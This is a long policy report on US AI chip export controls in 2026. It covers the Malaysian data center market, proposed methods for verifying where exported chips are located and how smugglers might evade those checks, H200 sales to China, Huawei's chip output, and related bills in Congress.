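A list of five countries also encourages smugglers to go through countries that aren't on it. A front company that can no longer order freely in Malaysia can try Poland or India, where exporters don't need a license for most buyers. This was the Biden administration's argument for controlling every country. The requirement based on customers applies everywhere, so moving to Poland wouldn't make a large rental to a Chinese company legal. But officials would have no license application to review before the chips arrived.

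### Where the customers might go

Chinese companies could replace American chips with Huawei's, either at home or in foreign data centers. An operator in Johor that loses its Chinese tenants might also buy Huawei chips to win them back. Supporters of selling American AI widely would count that as two losses, since both the operator and the tenants would start writing software for a competitor's chips.

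For now, Huawei's small output limits this. The more immediate risk is that Chinese companies will keep using American chips through arrangements that are harder to detect, such as many small rentals or contracts through intermediaries.

### Reactions in Asia

On November 17, China's Commerce Ministry warned of countermeasures but did not specify any. Foreign Ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun said China would "do what is necessary" to protect its rights.

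Malaysia chose to cooperate. Johari said data center operators should comply with the rule, according to AsiaOne's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026). He also asked Washington to clarify the license requirements and how they affect services to third parties, according to The Star's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, investigates alleged re-exports* (2026). The government planned to notify all 117 approved projects once it had official word from the United States, according to Malaysiakini's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, probes alleged re-exports* (2026). After Megaspeed was blacklisted, the government told operators not to host, lease space to or provide services to the seven companies.

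Malaysia has a lot to lose from a conflict with either the United States or China. Data centers and cloud computing accounted for 123.5 billion ringgit (about US$30 billion), or 35 percent, of the investment it approved in the first nine months of 2026. Across all industries, the United States was its largest foreign investor, with about 60 billion ringgit, while China contributed about 38 billion.

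Investors reacted quickly to the rule, and shares in MN Holdings, a Malaysian data center company, fell by as much as 19 percent on November 17, according to EconoTimes' *Malaysian Data Center Stocks Fall After U.S. AI Chip Rule* (2026). Some financing had stalled even before the rule. *Malaysia says it is working with S’pore, US to curb chip smuggling* (Teoh, 2026), published on November 13, cited banking executives who said about half of the financing deals for upcoming Malaysian data centers were on hold. Lenders were worried at the time about the smuggling investigation and the prospect of new controls.

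The Shanghai-based source who spoke to Mustaffa predicted that up to half of the future capacity under contract in Southeast Asia "may not happen". Samuel Tan, a property consultant in Johor, was less pessimistic. He said that investors had become more selective but had not left, and that projects without a clear way to comply would have the most trouble raising money. Both views could be right if much of the contracted capacity was already speculative. Data centers that host social media and online shopping may suffer less, partly because of the exception for recommender systems.

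### The Remote Access Security Act

Congress could regulate remote access more directly. In 2025 Lawler introduced the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend US export controls to the remote use of controlled technology. When BIS released its rule, the House had passed the bill, but it was not yet law. If the Senate doesn't pass it before the current Congress ends in early January 2027, supporters will have to introduce it again.

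The November rule makes the bill less urgent but doesn't replace it. Under the rule, BIS still has to connect a rental to the export, reexport or transfer of a chip. The rule therefore appears not to cover chips that have never left the United States, so a Chinese company might still rent a large cluster in Texas without anyone needing a license under it. A law that covered remote access itself could close that gap. It would also give BIS a firmer answer to operators who cite its 2009 and 2014 opinions, and a future administration could not repeal it by issuing another rule.

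## Checking where exported chips are

A government that sells chips on condition that they stay in Malaysia, or trades them for a promise to keep Chinese customers out, needs to be able to check whether the buyer complies. Tao Burga of the Institute for Progress says in AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has no reliable way to know where chips end up after the first export.

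*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) reviews ten methods that BIS, exporters or outside auditors could have working within about a year. Six locate chips, two check who the buyers are, and two check what customers do with the computing power.

### Measuring distance by signal delay

The cheapest way to check many chips at once relies on the fact that no signal can travel faster than light. Advanced AI chips already contain a secret cryptographic key, which is different in every chip. A trusted server at a known location, called a landmark, can use that key to check the chip's distance:

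1. The landmark sends the chip a random number, called a challenge, and starts a timer.
2. The chip uses its secret key to sign the number, and sends the signature back.
3. The landmark stops the timer and checks the signature, which shows which chip replied. The number is new each time, so nobody can prepare the reply in advance.
4. The landmark converts the time into the greatest distance the signal could have covered.

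Light in optical fiber travels about 200 kilometers per millisecond, and the signal has to go out and back, so:

maximum distance = round-trip time × 200 km per millisecond ÷ 2

A reply that takes 10 milliseconds therefore comes from a chip no more than about 1,000 kilometers away. If the landmark is in Singapore, that rules out China, because even the southern island of Hainan is nearly 2,000 kilometers away. A chip in Shenzhen, about 2,600 kilometers from Singapore, would need at least 26 milliseconds.

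The true distance is usually much shorter than the limit, because cables don't run in straight lines, routers delay traffic, and the chip takes time to sign. Suppose a chip in Johor is 50 kilometers from the landmark. Light would need half a millisecond for the round trip, but if the network and the signing add 5 milliseconds, the test shows only that the chip is within 550 kilometers, which still rules out Hainan. If they add 25 milliseconds, the limit grows to 2,550 kilometers and no longer rules it out. Repeating the test and keeping the fastest reply removes delays from temporary congestion, but not from an indirect cable route.

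The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, concluded in *Location Verification for AI Chips* that timing a chip's replies to landmark servers is much less precise than GPS but harder to fake, and precise enough to help enforce export controls. The precision needed depends on the place. Hanoi is less than 200 kilometers from China, so a chip that replied to a landmark server in Hanoi within 2 milliseconds could still be in a data center across the border.

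### How a smuggler could defeat it

A smuggler can easily delay a reply, but this only makes the chip look farther away. The delay could still help a smuggler whose chips are in China if BIS treats slow replies as harmless network trouble. But if BIS investigates every slow reply, it will also investigate honest companies with poor connections.

Making a chip look closer is harder. Avellar and Grunewald warn that a smuggler could cut the delay with dark fiber (private lines that carry no other traffic) and other fast connections. How much this helps depends on how BIS sets the limit. If BIS subtracts a typical internet delay to get a tighter estimate, a chip on a private line will seem closer than it is. If BIS uses the formula above, a private fiber line wouldn't help, but a radio link might, since radio signals travel through air at about 300 kilometers per millisecond. At that speed, a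 reply received after 10 milliseconds could come from 1,500 kilometers away.

The most serious attack is to steal a chip's secret key. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, point out that anyone who extracts the key can fake the chip's location. A smuggler could leave a small computer in Johor to sign challenges with the stolen key, so that replies arrive on time while the chip is used in Shenzhen. A smuggler who takes control of a landmark can also falsify the measurements.

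The method also can't find a chip in a crate or a warehouse, because the chip has to be installed and connected before it can reply. For that stage, American authorities have secretly put tracking devices in shipments they considered likely to be diverted, according to a Reuters report quoted in Reason's *Trump's Tracking of AI Chip Shipments Exposes Flaws in His Export Control* (2025). These devices track a shipment only until someone finds them or unpacks the servers.

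Chips that never reply are suspicious too, but BIS can notice them only if it knows which chips should have replied. Avellar and Grunewald therefore want a central registry of each chip's serial number, owner and location.

### Inspections, cameras and records

The other ways of locating chips rely on people looking at machines or paperwork. The table compares them with the delay method, using Avellar and Grunewald's effectiveness ratings.

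| Method | Cost | Coverage | Main weakness | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signal delay | Under $1 million to develop, then $2.5–12.5 million a year for landmarks | Every connected chip that supports it | Stolen keys and compromised landmarks | High |
| Site visit | High, mostly staff time and travel | A sample of chips at a few sites | Staged equipment | High |
| Live video | Lower than a visit | A sample of chips at more sites | Faked or staged video | Medium |
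| Random return of chips | Shipping, plus storage and trained staff at embassies | A sample from any registered owner | Substitute chips, and the need for a registry | High |
| Record audit | Low if software reads the documents | Mainly direct sales by American companies | Forged papers and later resale | Low |

The ratings are the two researchers' judgments, not test results, and "high" seems generous for the delay method. They define "high" as difficult to evade even for well-resourced groups linked to a government, yet they list several ways around this method. *Tracking AI Chips*, from Georgetown University's research center CSET, also prefers delay checks to video and mailed-in chips, but argues that the delay method's shortcomings have received too little attention.

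The Super Micro case shows how a site visit can fail. According to the indictment, the defendants replaced servers that had already gone to China with non-working replicas, to which they attached manufacturer labels and serial number stickers. One defendant allegedly posed as an assistant from the data center's local law firm during the inspection. Avellar and Grunewald recommend that inspectors check the credentials of everyone who meets them, check the labels for tampering, and make sure the machines run. A powered-on chip can also prove its identity with its secret key, which can't be faked with a sticker.

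Inspectors also need to know which chips should be at a site. License applications and export filings show how many chips BIS has allowed a buyer to receive over time, but the ordinary record-keeping rules don't require an up-to-date inventory. BIS does require one from data centers with validated end user status.

Video can come from fixed cameras or from an employee who carries a camera through the building while an auditor directs them. Someone could replace the video with AI-generated footage, so the auditor should ask staff to do unpredictable things, such as hold up a code or open a particular rack. Avellar and Grunewald also suggest using laser scanners to monitor the space around the equipment, an idea from nuclear inspections, so that a cheat would have to fool the cameras and scanners at the same time.

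Under random returns, BIS would pick serial numbers and give the owners 24 to 48 hours to send those chips to a US embassy or consulate. Data centers already replace broken chips, at a rate of about 0.45 percent a year in a study of 1,056 A100s and H100s. Smugglers could still fly a chip back from China in time, since a flight from Shenzhen to Kuala Lumpur takes about four hours.

An inspector can detect that a large share of a company's chips is missing by asking to see a few chosen at random. If a fraction *f* is missing and the inspector asks to see *n* chips, the chance of including at least one missing chip is 1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ. Nvidia could not find about 50,000 of Megaspeed's 136,000 processors, or 37 percent, so ten random requests would have had a 99 percent chance of including at least one of them. If only 1 percent were missing, an inspector would need about 300 requests for a 95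 percent chance.

In a records audit, the auditor traces a sample of chips through contracts, waybills and warehouse logs. This works reasonably well when an American company sells directly to the user. But many chips pass through several resellers, and a foreign reseller may not share its records.

### Why one check is not enough

Avellar and Grunewald recommend using the methods in layers. Delay checks would run continuously on all connected chips, video sessions would confirm the results from time to time, and inspectors would visit the riskiest sites and those with unexplained results.

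Combining checks helps mainly because a smuggler has to defeat different kinds of evidence. Suppose one check misses 40 percent of diverted shipments and another misses 50 percent. If their failures are unrelated, the two together miss only 20 percent. But someone who forges serial number stickers will probably also forge the inventory, so adding a record audit to a visual inspection helps less than this calculation suggests. Combining a delay check with a visit works better, because a smuggler would need both stolen keys and convincing hardware.

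Nuclear inspectors learned to look beyond the sites a country declares. The International Atomic Energy Agency concentrated on declared facilities in Iraq and failed to detect a secret weapons program in the late 1980s. It later began to use a wider range of information about each country. Chip inspectors could make the same mistake if they visited only the data centers buyers named on their forms.

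### A chip's location and its user

Locating a chip doesn't reveal who is renting it, as Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* points out. The article also argues that real-time tracking is not feasible at scale, but that objection has weakened as chipmakers have developed the technology.

An exporter can check a buyer with commercial software that searches company filings in many countries for hidden owners. But the results depend on the quality of the software's data, and a check before the sale can't show who will rent the chips a year later.

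For that, an auditor needs the cloud company's allocation logs and bills. Avellar and Grunewald propose adding up the computing each customer receives:

total operations = peak operations per second × share of peak used × seconds of use × number of chips

This total reflects how long a customer uses the chips, which a count of chips does not. A customer could split its work among several cloud companies to keep each total low. The researchers suggest that cloud companies share warnings, as banks do to detect fraud.

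The November 2026 rule's limits on serving Chinese companies have made such audits much more useful.

### Nvidia's software and the fear of remote control

Researchers have built a rudimentary version of the delay check for the H100. Nvidia has confirmed that it is developing its own, reportedly for its Blackwell chips first. Other companies are also entering the market. For instance, GeoComply's *Location verification for export controls* advertises a product for detecting smuggled chips.

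Nvidia announced its Fleet Intelligence software in December 2025 as an optional tool for customers who wanted to monitor their chips. On November 30, 2026, it said it would require "neoclouds", newer cloud companies that mostly rent out AI chips, to use the software if they are based outside the United States. The software lets them verify the identity and location of their chips for BIS audits. Martin (2026), in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, notes that the software is free and that the new policy matters most to Nvidia's partners in countries such as Malaysia and Singapore.

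Fleet Intelligence covered just over 100,000 chips at the time of the announcement, fewer than Megaspeed alone had imported. Nvidia also says it will keep visiting customers after delivery to check that products are where they should be. These checks should help, but Nvidia loses a customer whenever it exposes one as a smuggler. CSET therefore recommends that a BIS-certified third party run the landmarks and collect the results.

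Nvidia has been much firmer in opposing remote shut-off, which would let someone disable a chip from a distance. In August 2025 its chief security officer, David Reber, rejected "kill switches", arguing that hackers would exploit them. He distinguished them from optional software that the owner controls. Nvidia has moved some way from that optional model by requiring Fleet Intelligence, though reporting a chip's location is still very different from disabling it.

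The two features are technically similar. Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips* reports that mature methods can already show where a chip was shipped and restrict where it is used. A manufacturer that can update a chip's software to answer a landmark could probably also update it to stop working when no landmark replies.

In July 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, summoned Nvidia to explain alleged back doors in its H20 chip. The regulator cited calls in the US Congress for location tracking and claims that Nvidia could already track its chips and shut them down. Nvidia denied that its chips had back doors.

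China benefits from discouraging both tracking and reliance on American chips, but buyers elsewhere may share its worry about remote shut-off. An Indian ministry might accept a system that reveals only that its chips are within 500 kilometers of Mumbai, but refuse chips that Washington could turn off during a trade dispute. The US government could reassure such buyers by letting outside experts inspect the software and by ruling out remote shut-off in the sale contract.

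### The Chip Security Act

In early December 2026, Congress was close to requiring location checks. Senator Tom Cotton, an Arkansas Republican, introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025. The original bill would have required "chip security mechanisms" in controlled AI chips and servers before export, according to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*. It would also have required exporters to report credible evidence of diversion, tampering or unauthorized use.

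In March 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee unanimously approved its version, which would require the Secretary of Commerce to mandate location verification by "techniques that are feasible and appropriate" when the bill becomes law. It did not require the delay method. Facility inspections, company statements or signals from the chips would all have been acceptable, according to a description of the draft in Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Rep. Foster Chip-Tracking Mandates Were Feasible, Report Says* (2026).

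Letting companies choose a method makes the law easier to apply to different products. CSET favors this flexibility at first so companies can test their systems before BIS decides whether to require a particular one. But a customer's signed statement is far weaker evidence than a signed reply from the chip itself. If BIS accepts statements alone, exporters could comply with the law while learning almost nothing new about where their chips are.

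The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, opposed the bill in March and called its requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat who cosponsors the bill, said Nvidia's representatives had told him in technical discussions, though never in writing, that of course they could do it. Nvidia didn't respond when MIT Technology Review asked it to confirm his account.

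Negotiators then added the bill to the annual defense bill, the National Defense Authorization Act. The Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released the agreed text on December 8. The Business Times' *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026) reported that Congress was on course to pass the defense bill within days. Tim Scott, the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, had approved adding the chip measures shortly before he questioned Nvidia's chief executive in public.

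Shepardson and Freifeld (2026) report in *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* that the defense bill contains new requirements for businesses to track their chips. A former White House official told them that the bill would also make the Commerce Department require licenses for remote access to AI chips. The House had not yet voted when they wrote. If the bill becomes law, the department will still have to implement the tracking requirement, and how much the requirement achieves will depend largely on which tracking methods the department accepts.

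### What BIS can afford to check

BIS has little capacity for extra work. Avellar and Grunewald blame its relatively small budget and outdated technology for many of its enforcement difficulties. CSET's *Trump’s AI Chip Export Push Stymied by Bureaucratic Bottleneck* (2026) summarizes an April Bloomberg report that staff shortages and licensing delays could also slow the administration's efforts to export more chips.

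The Trump administration has asked for $450 million for BIS in fiscal year 2027, more than twice the $191 million that Congress provided for 2024. Nvidia takes in $450 million about every eight and a half hours at its latest quarterly rate. BIS has to use its budget to cover every controlled product, from machine tools to aircraft parts. Avellar and Grunewald don't expect even the requested increase to close the gap.

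Inspections take a lot of staff. Suppose two inspectors need a week to prepare for a site, visit it and write their report. Annual visits to Malaysia's 117 approved data center projects, once they are all built, would take 234 person-weeks, or about five full-time inspectors. Covering dozens of countries would take far more inspectors, even with only one visit per site each year.

The delay method is cheap by comparison. Even the highest estimate for running the landmarks, $12.5 million a year, is about what Megaspeed paid for 370 processors. CSET calls the cost of location checks "feasible but non-trivial", and it is probably right to see the checks as a source of leads for investigators. BIS would still need people to follow up those leads, and its backlog could grow if the system flagged thousands of honest companies.

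Avellar and Grunewald would move much of the routine work to private auditors accredited by BIS, though no accreditation system exists yet. An auditor whom the exporter chooses and pays has a reason to be lenient, so BIS would have to recheck some audits and bar auditors who missed obvious problems. It could also assign auditors at random and charge exporters a standard fee. BIS could then concentrate its own inspectors on large clusters and on sites where chips have stopped responding.

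## Direct sales to China and competition from Huawei

Nvidia argues that when the United States blocks AI chip sales to China, Huawei and other Chinese chipmakers get the customers. In April 2026 Jensen Huang said that conceding the Chinese market was "a disservice to our country", according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026). Events since 2025 partly test this argument, because the United States first blocked sales and then allowed them, while China kept out many of the chips the United States had approved.

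### From the H20 to the H200

Nvidia designed the H20 to stay just under the October 2023 thresholds. It performs about 296 trillion 8-bit operations per second, so its total processing performance (TPP) is 296 × 8 = 2,368, or 15 percent of the H100's. Its memory bandwidth, about 4,000 gigabytes per second, is much closer to that of the better chips.

Memory speed matters because a model has to read its weights from memory for every token it generates. For a model with 70 billion weights stored at one byte each, this limits an H20 to about 57 tokens a second for a single user. The H200 has nearly seven times the TPP, but its memory moves 4,800 gigabytes per second, so its limit is about 69. The H200's extra processing power matters much more for training or for serving many users at once.

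In April 2025 the US government told Nvidia that it would need a license to sell the H20 to China, citing the risk that the chips would end up in a Chinese supercomputer. It reversed course in July. In August Nvidia and its rival AMD agreed to give the government 15 percent of their revenue from sales of such chips to China, after President Trump asked for 20.

The arrangement was legally doubtful. The Constitution forbids taxes on exports, and the Export Control Reform Act forbids charging a fee for considering a license application. Nvidia told investors that month that the government had not published a regulation for collecting the money.

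The US government had little to collect, because Beijing was discouraging Chinese companies from buying the H20. Nvidia sold about $50 million worth in the quarter that ended in October 2025, and a 15 percent share of that would be $7.5 million.

In December 2025, after a summit with Xi Jinping, Trump said he would allow sales of the far more powerful H200 to approved Chinese customers. This time the government would take 25 percent, on a firmer legal basis. TSMC makes the chips in Taiwan, and the United States charges a 25 percent tariff when they enter the country on their way to China, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). An import tariff avoids the constitutional ban on export taxes, although the money comes from the same sale.

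The usual reason for selling chips to China is to keep Chinese developers from switching to Huawei, but the tariff works against this by raising the price of American chips, which makes Huawei's more attractive. The tariff also gives the government a financial interest in approving sales that it is supposed to judge on security grounds.

### Which chips the January 2026 rule covers

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) put the H200 decision into the regulations on January 15, 2026. A chip qualifies for case-by-case review if its TPP is below 21,000 and its "total DRAM bandwidth", the speed at which it exchanges data with its working memory, is below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The table applies both limits to manufacturers' specifications, using approximate figures for the newer chips.

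| Chip | TPP | Memory bandwidth (GB/s) | Below both limits? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H200 | 15,832 | 4,800 | Yes |
| AMD MI325X | 20,900 | 6,000 | Yes |
| Nvidia B200 (Blackwell) | 36,000 | 8,000 | No |
| Nvidia GB300 (Blackwell) | 60,000 | 8,000 | No |

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) names the H200 and AMD's MI325X as examples in the rule. The H200 passes easily because it uses the same processor design as the H100, with more and faster memory. The MI325X is less than 1 percent under the TPP limit, which suggests that BIS set the limit with that chip in mind.

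Half of a GB300 would still exceed the TPP limit, at about 30,000. Half of a B200 would be below both limits, with a TPP of about 18,000 and a memory bandwidth of 4,000 gigabytes per second. But the rule's summary restricts case-by-case review to chips that were already on sale in the United States when BIS published the rule, so Nvidia could not qualify a new half-size Blackwell chip on performance alone.

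### The conditions on supply, testing and customers

An applicant must certify that exports to China will not delay any American customer's order for use in the United States, whether the order is for the chip to be exported or for another of the seller's advanced chips. It must also show that the exports will not divert factory capacity from chips for American users that are made with similar or more advanced processes.

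Read strictly, that condition is hard to meet during a shortage. TSMC makes the H200 and Blackwell chips with closely related processes, so a wafer used for one might have been used for the other. Whether applicants can meet the condition depends largely on how BIS treats "normal lead times", which the rule lets them take into account.

The second supply condition caps the total computing power of each chip model exported to China and Macau at half of what the seller has shipped to American customers for use in the United States since that model went on sale. A company that has shipped a million H200s to such customers can send up to 500,000 to China and Macau. The cap never shrinks, because it counts all past American sales, but it stops growing once American customers move to newer chips. It would also rule out a new chip designed only for China, as the H20 was, because such a chip would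 have no American sales.

Before export, an independent laboratory must confirm each shipment's specifications. The laboratory must be headquartered in the United States, do the testing there and have no financial stake in the sale. It may test a sample from each batch. The tests should detect stronger chips shipped under a weaker chip's name, but they provide no information about the buyer.

Case-by-case review applies only to exports from the United States. If Nvidia shipped H200s directly from Taiwan to Shenzhen, BIS would apply a presumption of denial. The requirement routes the chips through the United States, where a laboratory can test them and customs can collect the tariff.

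The remaining conditions concern customers:

- The chips may not go to military or intelligence users, to weapons programs or to companies on the Entity List, and such parties may not use them remotely.
- The buyer must describe its physical security and how it screens its own customers.
- The applicant must list intended cloud customers that are based in China, Macau, Russia, Iran, North Korea, Belarus, Cuba or Venezuela, or have a parent company there.
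- If the buyer rents out the chips, neither it nor its customers may pass on model weights trained on them to users not disclosed on the license, unless BIS agrees.

The restriction on weights fits poorly with the practice of many Chinese developers, who publish their models for anyone to download. A start-up that trained a model on H200s rented from Alibaba and then published the weights would be giving them to millions of undisclosed users, including the Chinese army. On its face, the condition forbids this without permission from BIS. But to enforce it, BIS would have to establish which chips the start-up had used in China, where American inspectors have little access.

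### Licenses, deliveries and the stock in Hong Kong

Washington approved H200 sales to ten Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance. James (2026) reported in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* that each company was understood to be allowed up to 100,000 chips, which would make a total of up to one million.

Very few chips reached China at first. In mid-July, *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal* (Li, 2026) described deliveries as negligible, with officials in Washington and Beijing scrutinizing the trade.

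China had introduced its own case-by-case import licenses for the chips. ByteDance and Tencent received the first deliveries in August, according to Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries*, but most of the chips Washington had licensed had to stay in Hong Kong. BIS treats Hong Kong as part of China, so once the chips were there, Beijing was the main obstacle to moving them to the mainland.

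By November about 600,000 H200s were in storage in Hong Kong. Several large Chinese internet companies had each received only about 10,000, according to Reuters reporting cited by AsiaOne. Tom's Hardware noted that Hong Kong can't power the chips. Nvidia's eight-chip H200 server draws up to 10.2 kilowatts, so 600,000 chips would draw up to about 765 megawatts before cooling.

The H200 has the same TPP as the H100, so the stored chips that the Chinese government was keeping out equal about 600,000 H100s. That is close to Epoch AI's median estimate of 660,000 H100 equivalents for all the computing power that smugglers brought into China by the end of 2025, and about half of what China then had from legal imports and its own factories.

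The sales figures do not fully match the stock. Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion in licensed Hopper-generation chips, which include the H200, in the quarter that ended on October 25, 2026. If that sum covered all 600,000 chips, each would have cost $4,000, a small fraction of the normal price. At $30,000 each, it would pay for 80,000 chips. Nvidia must have recorded most of the 600,000 in another period or region, or someone other than the Chinese buyers still owns them.

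Even that quarter's sales were only about 2 percent of Nvidia's revenue, but they were more than the company had expected. When Nvidia shipped the first H200s to China in August, it forecast no data center revenue from the country (Stan, 2026, *Nvidia ships first H200 chips to China, but expects no data-centre revenue*).

On November 17 Colette Kress, then Nvidia's interim chief executive, said the company was no longer shipping licensed Hopper products to China and had no current plans to ship more. She gave no reason, but Beijing's import limits alone could explain the decision, since there is little reason to add to a stock that can't leave Hong Kong. Politics may also have contributed. Nvidia was under investigation over Megaspeed, and its new chair, Harvey Jones, said that "national security dynamics are making major changes in our marketplace", according to Bloomberg's *Nvidia Stops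 Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026).

BIS left the route open. Faisal (2026) noted in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* that the United States still allowed H200 sales case by case in early December.

### Affiliates of listed companies

Washington used a separate export control rule as leverage in its trade truce with China. On September 30, 2025, BIS extended Entity List restrictions to any company in which companies on the list together own at least 50 percent, directly or indirectly. If one listed company owns 30 percent of a business in Shenzhen and another owns 25 percent, their combined 55 percent stake subjects the business to the same restrictions they face. Previously, a listed company could often buy American goods through a subsidiary that BIS had not named.

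BIS suspended this affiliates rule on November 10, 2025, after the two governments agreed on the truce. In its Federal Register notice, BIS said it expected the suspension to reduce license applications by 245 over the year. The restrictions were due to return automatically on November 10, 2026.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) keeps that expansion suspended until January 10, 2027. China's Commerce Ministry announced a matching step on November 9, suspending its own export controls on 16 American entities for another two months. The ministry said this followed from the eighth round of trade talks, according to Xinhua's *China extends suspension of export controls on 16 U.S. entities* (2026).

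The affiliates rule would have a limited effect on AI chip exports because exporters already need a license to supply any company with a Chinese parent. The January rule excludes companies subject to the Entity List from receiving H200s, and the affiliates rule's main effect would be to extend that exclusion to their majority-owned subsidiaries.

The suspension could matter more for Chinese chip production. Huawei and SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker, are both on the Entity List, but for now their unlisted subsidiaries can still buy some tools, parts and software that the parent companies can't. So during 2026 the United States offered China a chip to compete with Huawei's while leaving open a possible source of supplies for Huawei's own chip production.

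### What Huawei can make

Huawei's main AI chip in 2025, the Ascend 910C, combines two processor dies in one package. A CloudMatrix 384 system contains 384 of these chips and performs about 300,000 trillion 16-bit operations per second, or about 780 trillion per chip. Each chip therefore has a TPP of about 780 × 16 = 12,500, roughly four-fifths of the H200's. The chip's memory bandwidth is about 3,200 gigabytes per second, two-thirds of the H200's.

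Huawei makes up for weaker chips by connecting more of them. Its CloudMatrix system has nearly twice the computing power of a rack of 72 Nvidia GB200s, but it uses more than five times as many chips and about four times as much electricity. China has plenty of electricity, so the number of chips limits Huawei more than power does.

Estimates of Chinese AI chip production vary widely. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year. Bloomberg reported in September 2025 that Huawei planned to make about 600,000 910Cs in 2026, roughly double its 2025 output, which implies about 300,000 that year. Cambricon, another Chinese designer, reportedly aimed for 500,000 AI chips in 2026. The 2026 figures are targets, and adding them together would be a mistake because both companies depend heavily on SMIC's most advanced production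 lines.

SMIC can't buy the extreme ultraviolet machines that TSMC uses to print the finest features, because the Netherlands does not allow ASML to sell them to China. It uses older machines and exposes some layers several times, which takes longer and creates more defects. If a wafer has room for 70 large dies and 40 percent of them work, it yields 28 good dies, enough for fourteen 910Cs at two dies each. If 60 percent worked, the same wafer would yield enough for 21. These percentages are illustrative, but better yields could raise Huawei's output quickly without a new factory.

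Huawei got some of its Ascend dies from TSMC rather than SMIC. CSIS estimated in 2025 that TSMC had made more than two million of them for companies acting on Huawei's behalf. Those dies would be enough for a million 910Cs if Huawei could get the memory for them. The November 2026 rule's tighter checks on chip designers should make such orders harder to place.

Memory is the other bottleneck. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make nearly all of the world's high-bandwidth memory, and the United States restricted its export to China in December 2024. Huawei had already stockpiled some, and Chinese manufacturers are trying to make their own.

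In September 2025 Huawei announced that its next chip, the Ascend 950, would use memory of its own design. The first version was to have a memory bandwidth of 1,600 gigabytes per second, a third of the H200's, and a later version 4,000. Huawei said the chip would perform 1,000 trillion 8-bit operations per second. That is a TPP, the measure used in US regulations, of 8,000, which is lower than the 910C's. The 950 may still run many models faster, because it handles low-precision formats that the 910C does not.

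Epoch AI forecasts that Huawei's 2026 output will provide less than 4 percent as much computing power as Nvidia's. Matching the 600,000 H200s in Hong Kong would take about 760,000 Ascend 910Cs, more than Huawei planned to make in all of 2026.

### Exports of Chinese chips

Huawei can take foreign markets from Nvidia only if it has chips to export. In 2025 Kessler expected most or all of Huawei's output to stay in China. In May 2025 a Malaysian deputy minister announced that her country would deploy 3,000 units of Huawei's Ascend technology, but her office withdrew the statement a day later. In May 2026 Huang claimed that Huawei was exporting around the world but gave no quantities.

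No public source gives a reliable total for exports of Huawei's Ascend chips. Exports may be growing, but Huawei has a strong reason to serve Chinese customers first while they want more chips than it can make. It could still easily place a few showpiece systems abroad, so a single announced sale is weak evidence that it is winning a market.

### Two readings of the record

People who think controls speed up Chinese self-reliance point to the shift in demand from Nvidia to Huawei. Before the controls, Chinese technology companies overwhelmingly chose Nvidia. Huang said in October 2025 that Nvidia's share of China's market for advanced AI chips had fallen from 95 percent to zero. Companies that once ignored Huawei had to adapt their software to its chips, find faults in the chips and help Huawei improve them. James draws a similar conclusion about the H200, writing that it was "already too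 late for Nvidia" when deliveries began.

On the other reading, China would have pursued self-reliance in chips even without US controls. It set up a national chip investment fund in 2014 and announced its Made in China 2025 industrial plan the following year, long before the United States restricted AI chips. When Washington later offered the H20 and then the H200, Beijing discouraged or limited purchases of both. If US permission had been the only obstacle, Beijing would have let in the 600,000 American chips in Hong Kong.

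Beijing's refusal is good evidence against the simplest form of Nvidia's claim, that Huawei gains customers because Washington blocks sales. Since August 2025, Beijing has often been stricter than Washington. But the refusal doesn't show what Beijing would have done if the United States had never imposed controls. Washington blocked the H20 with almost no warning, which gave Beijing reason to avoid depending on US suppliers again, even if that required major sacrifices.

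Both readings can be partly right, because limits on finished chips send customers to Huawei while limits on chipmaking machines and memory restrict how many chips it can make. Suppose Chinese companies want the equivalent of 2 million H100s in a year and domestic factories can make 500,000. If the United States sells them another 600,000, the total of 1.1 million is still short of demand, so the Chinese factories sell everything they make. American chips would begin to displace Chinese ones only after imports passed 1.5 million.

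In that situation, an American sale mainly adds to Chinese computing power, but it could still hurt Huawei by lowering prices. If competition cut the price of 500,000 chips from $20,000 to $18,000 each, their makers would lose $1 billion that they might have spent on research. So the White House adviser Sriram Krishnan could be right that American sales take revenue from Huawei, even while Huawei sells every chip it makes.

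The argument for selling becomes stronger as Chinese factories catch up with demand, because each American sale would then replace a Chinese one and add less to China's total supply of chips. The argument is weakest during a shortage, as there was when the United States approved the H200.

### Bills in Congress

In 2025 and 2026, members of Congress tried to take some of these decisions away from the president. The GAIN AI Act would have required chipmakers to offer advanced chips to American customers before selling them to China and other countries of concern. The Senate included it in its version of the annual defense bill in October 2025, but negotiators dropped it from the final text that December. In January 2026, BIS adopted part of the idea in its H200 rule, which requires exporters to certify that American orders come first. The bill would have given American buyers a legal right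 to the first offer, whereas BIS relies on the seller's certificate and whatever checks it decides to make.

The AI OVERWATCH Act began in the House as a proposal to let Congress review large chip exports to China the way it reviews major arms sales. Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, got it into the Senate's next defense bill in July 2026, according to WBIW's *Sen. Banks secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026).

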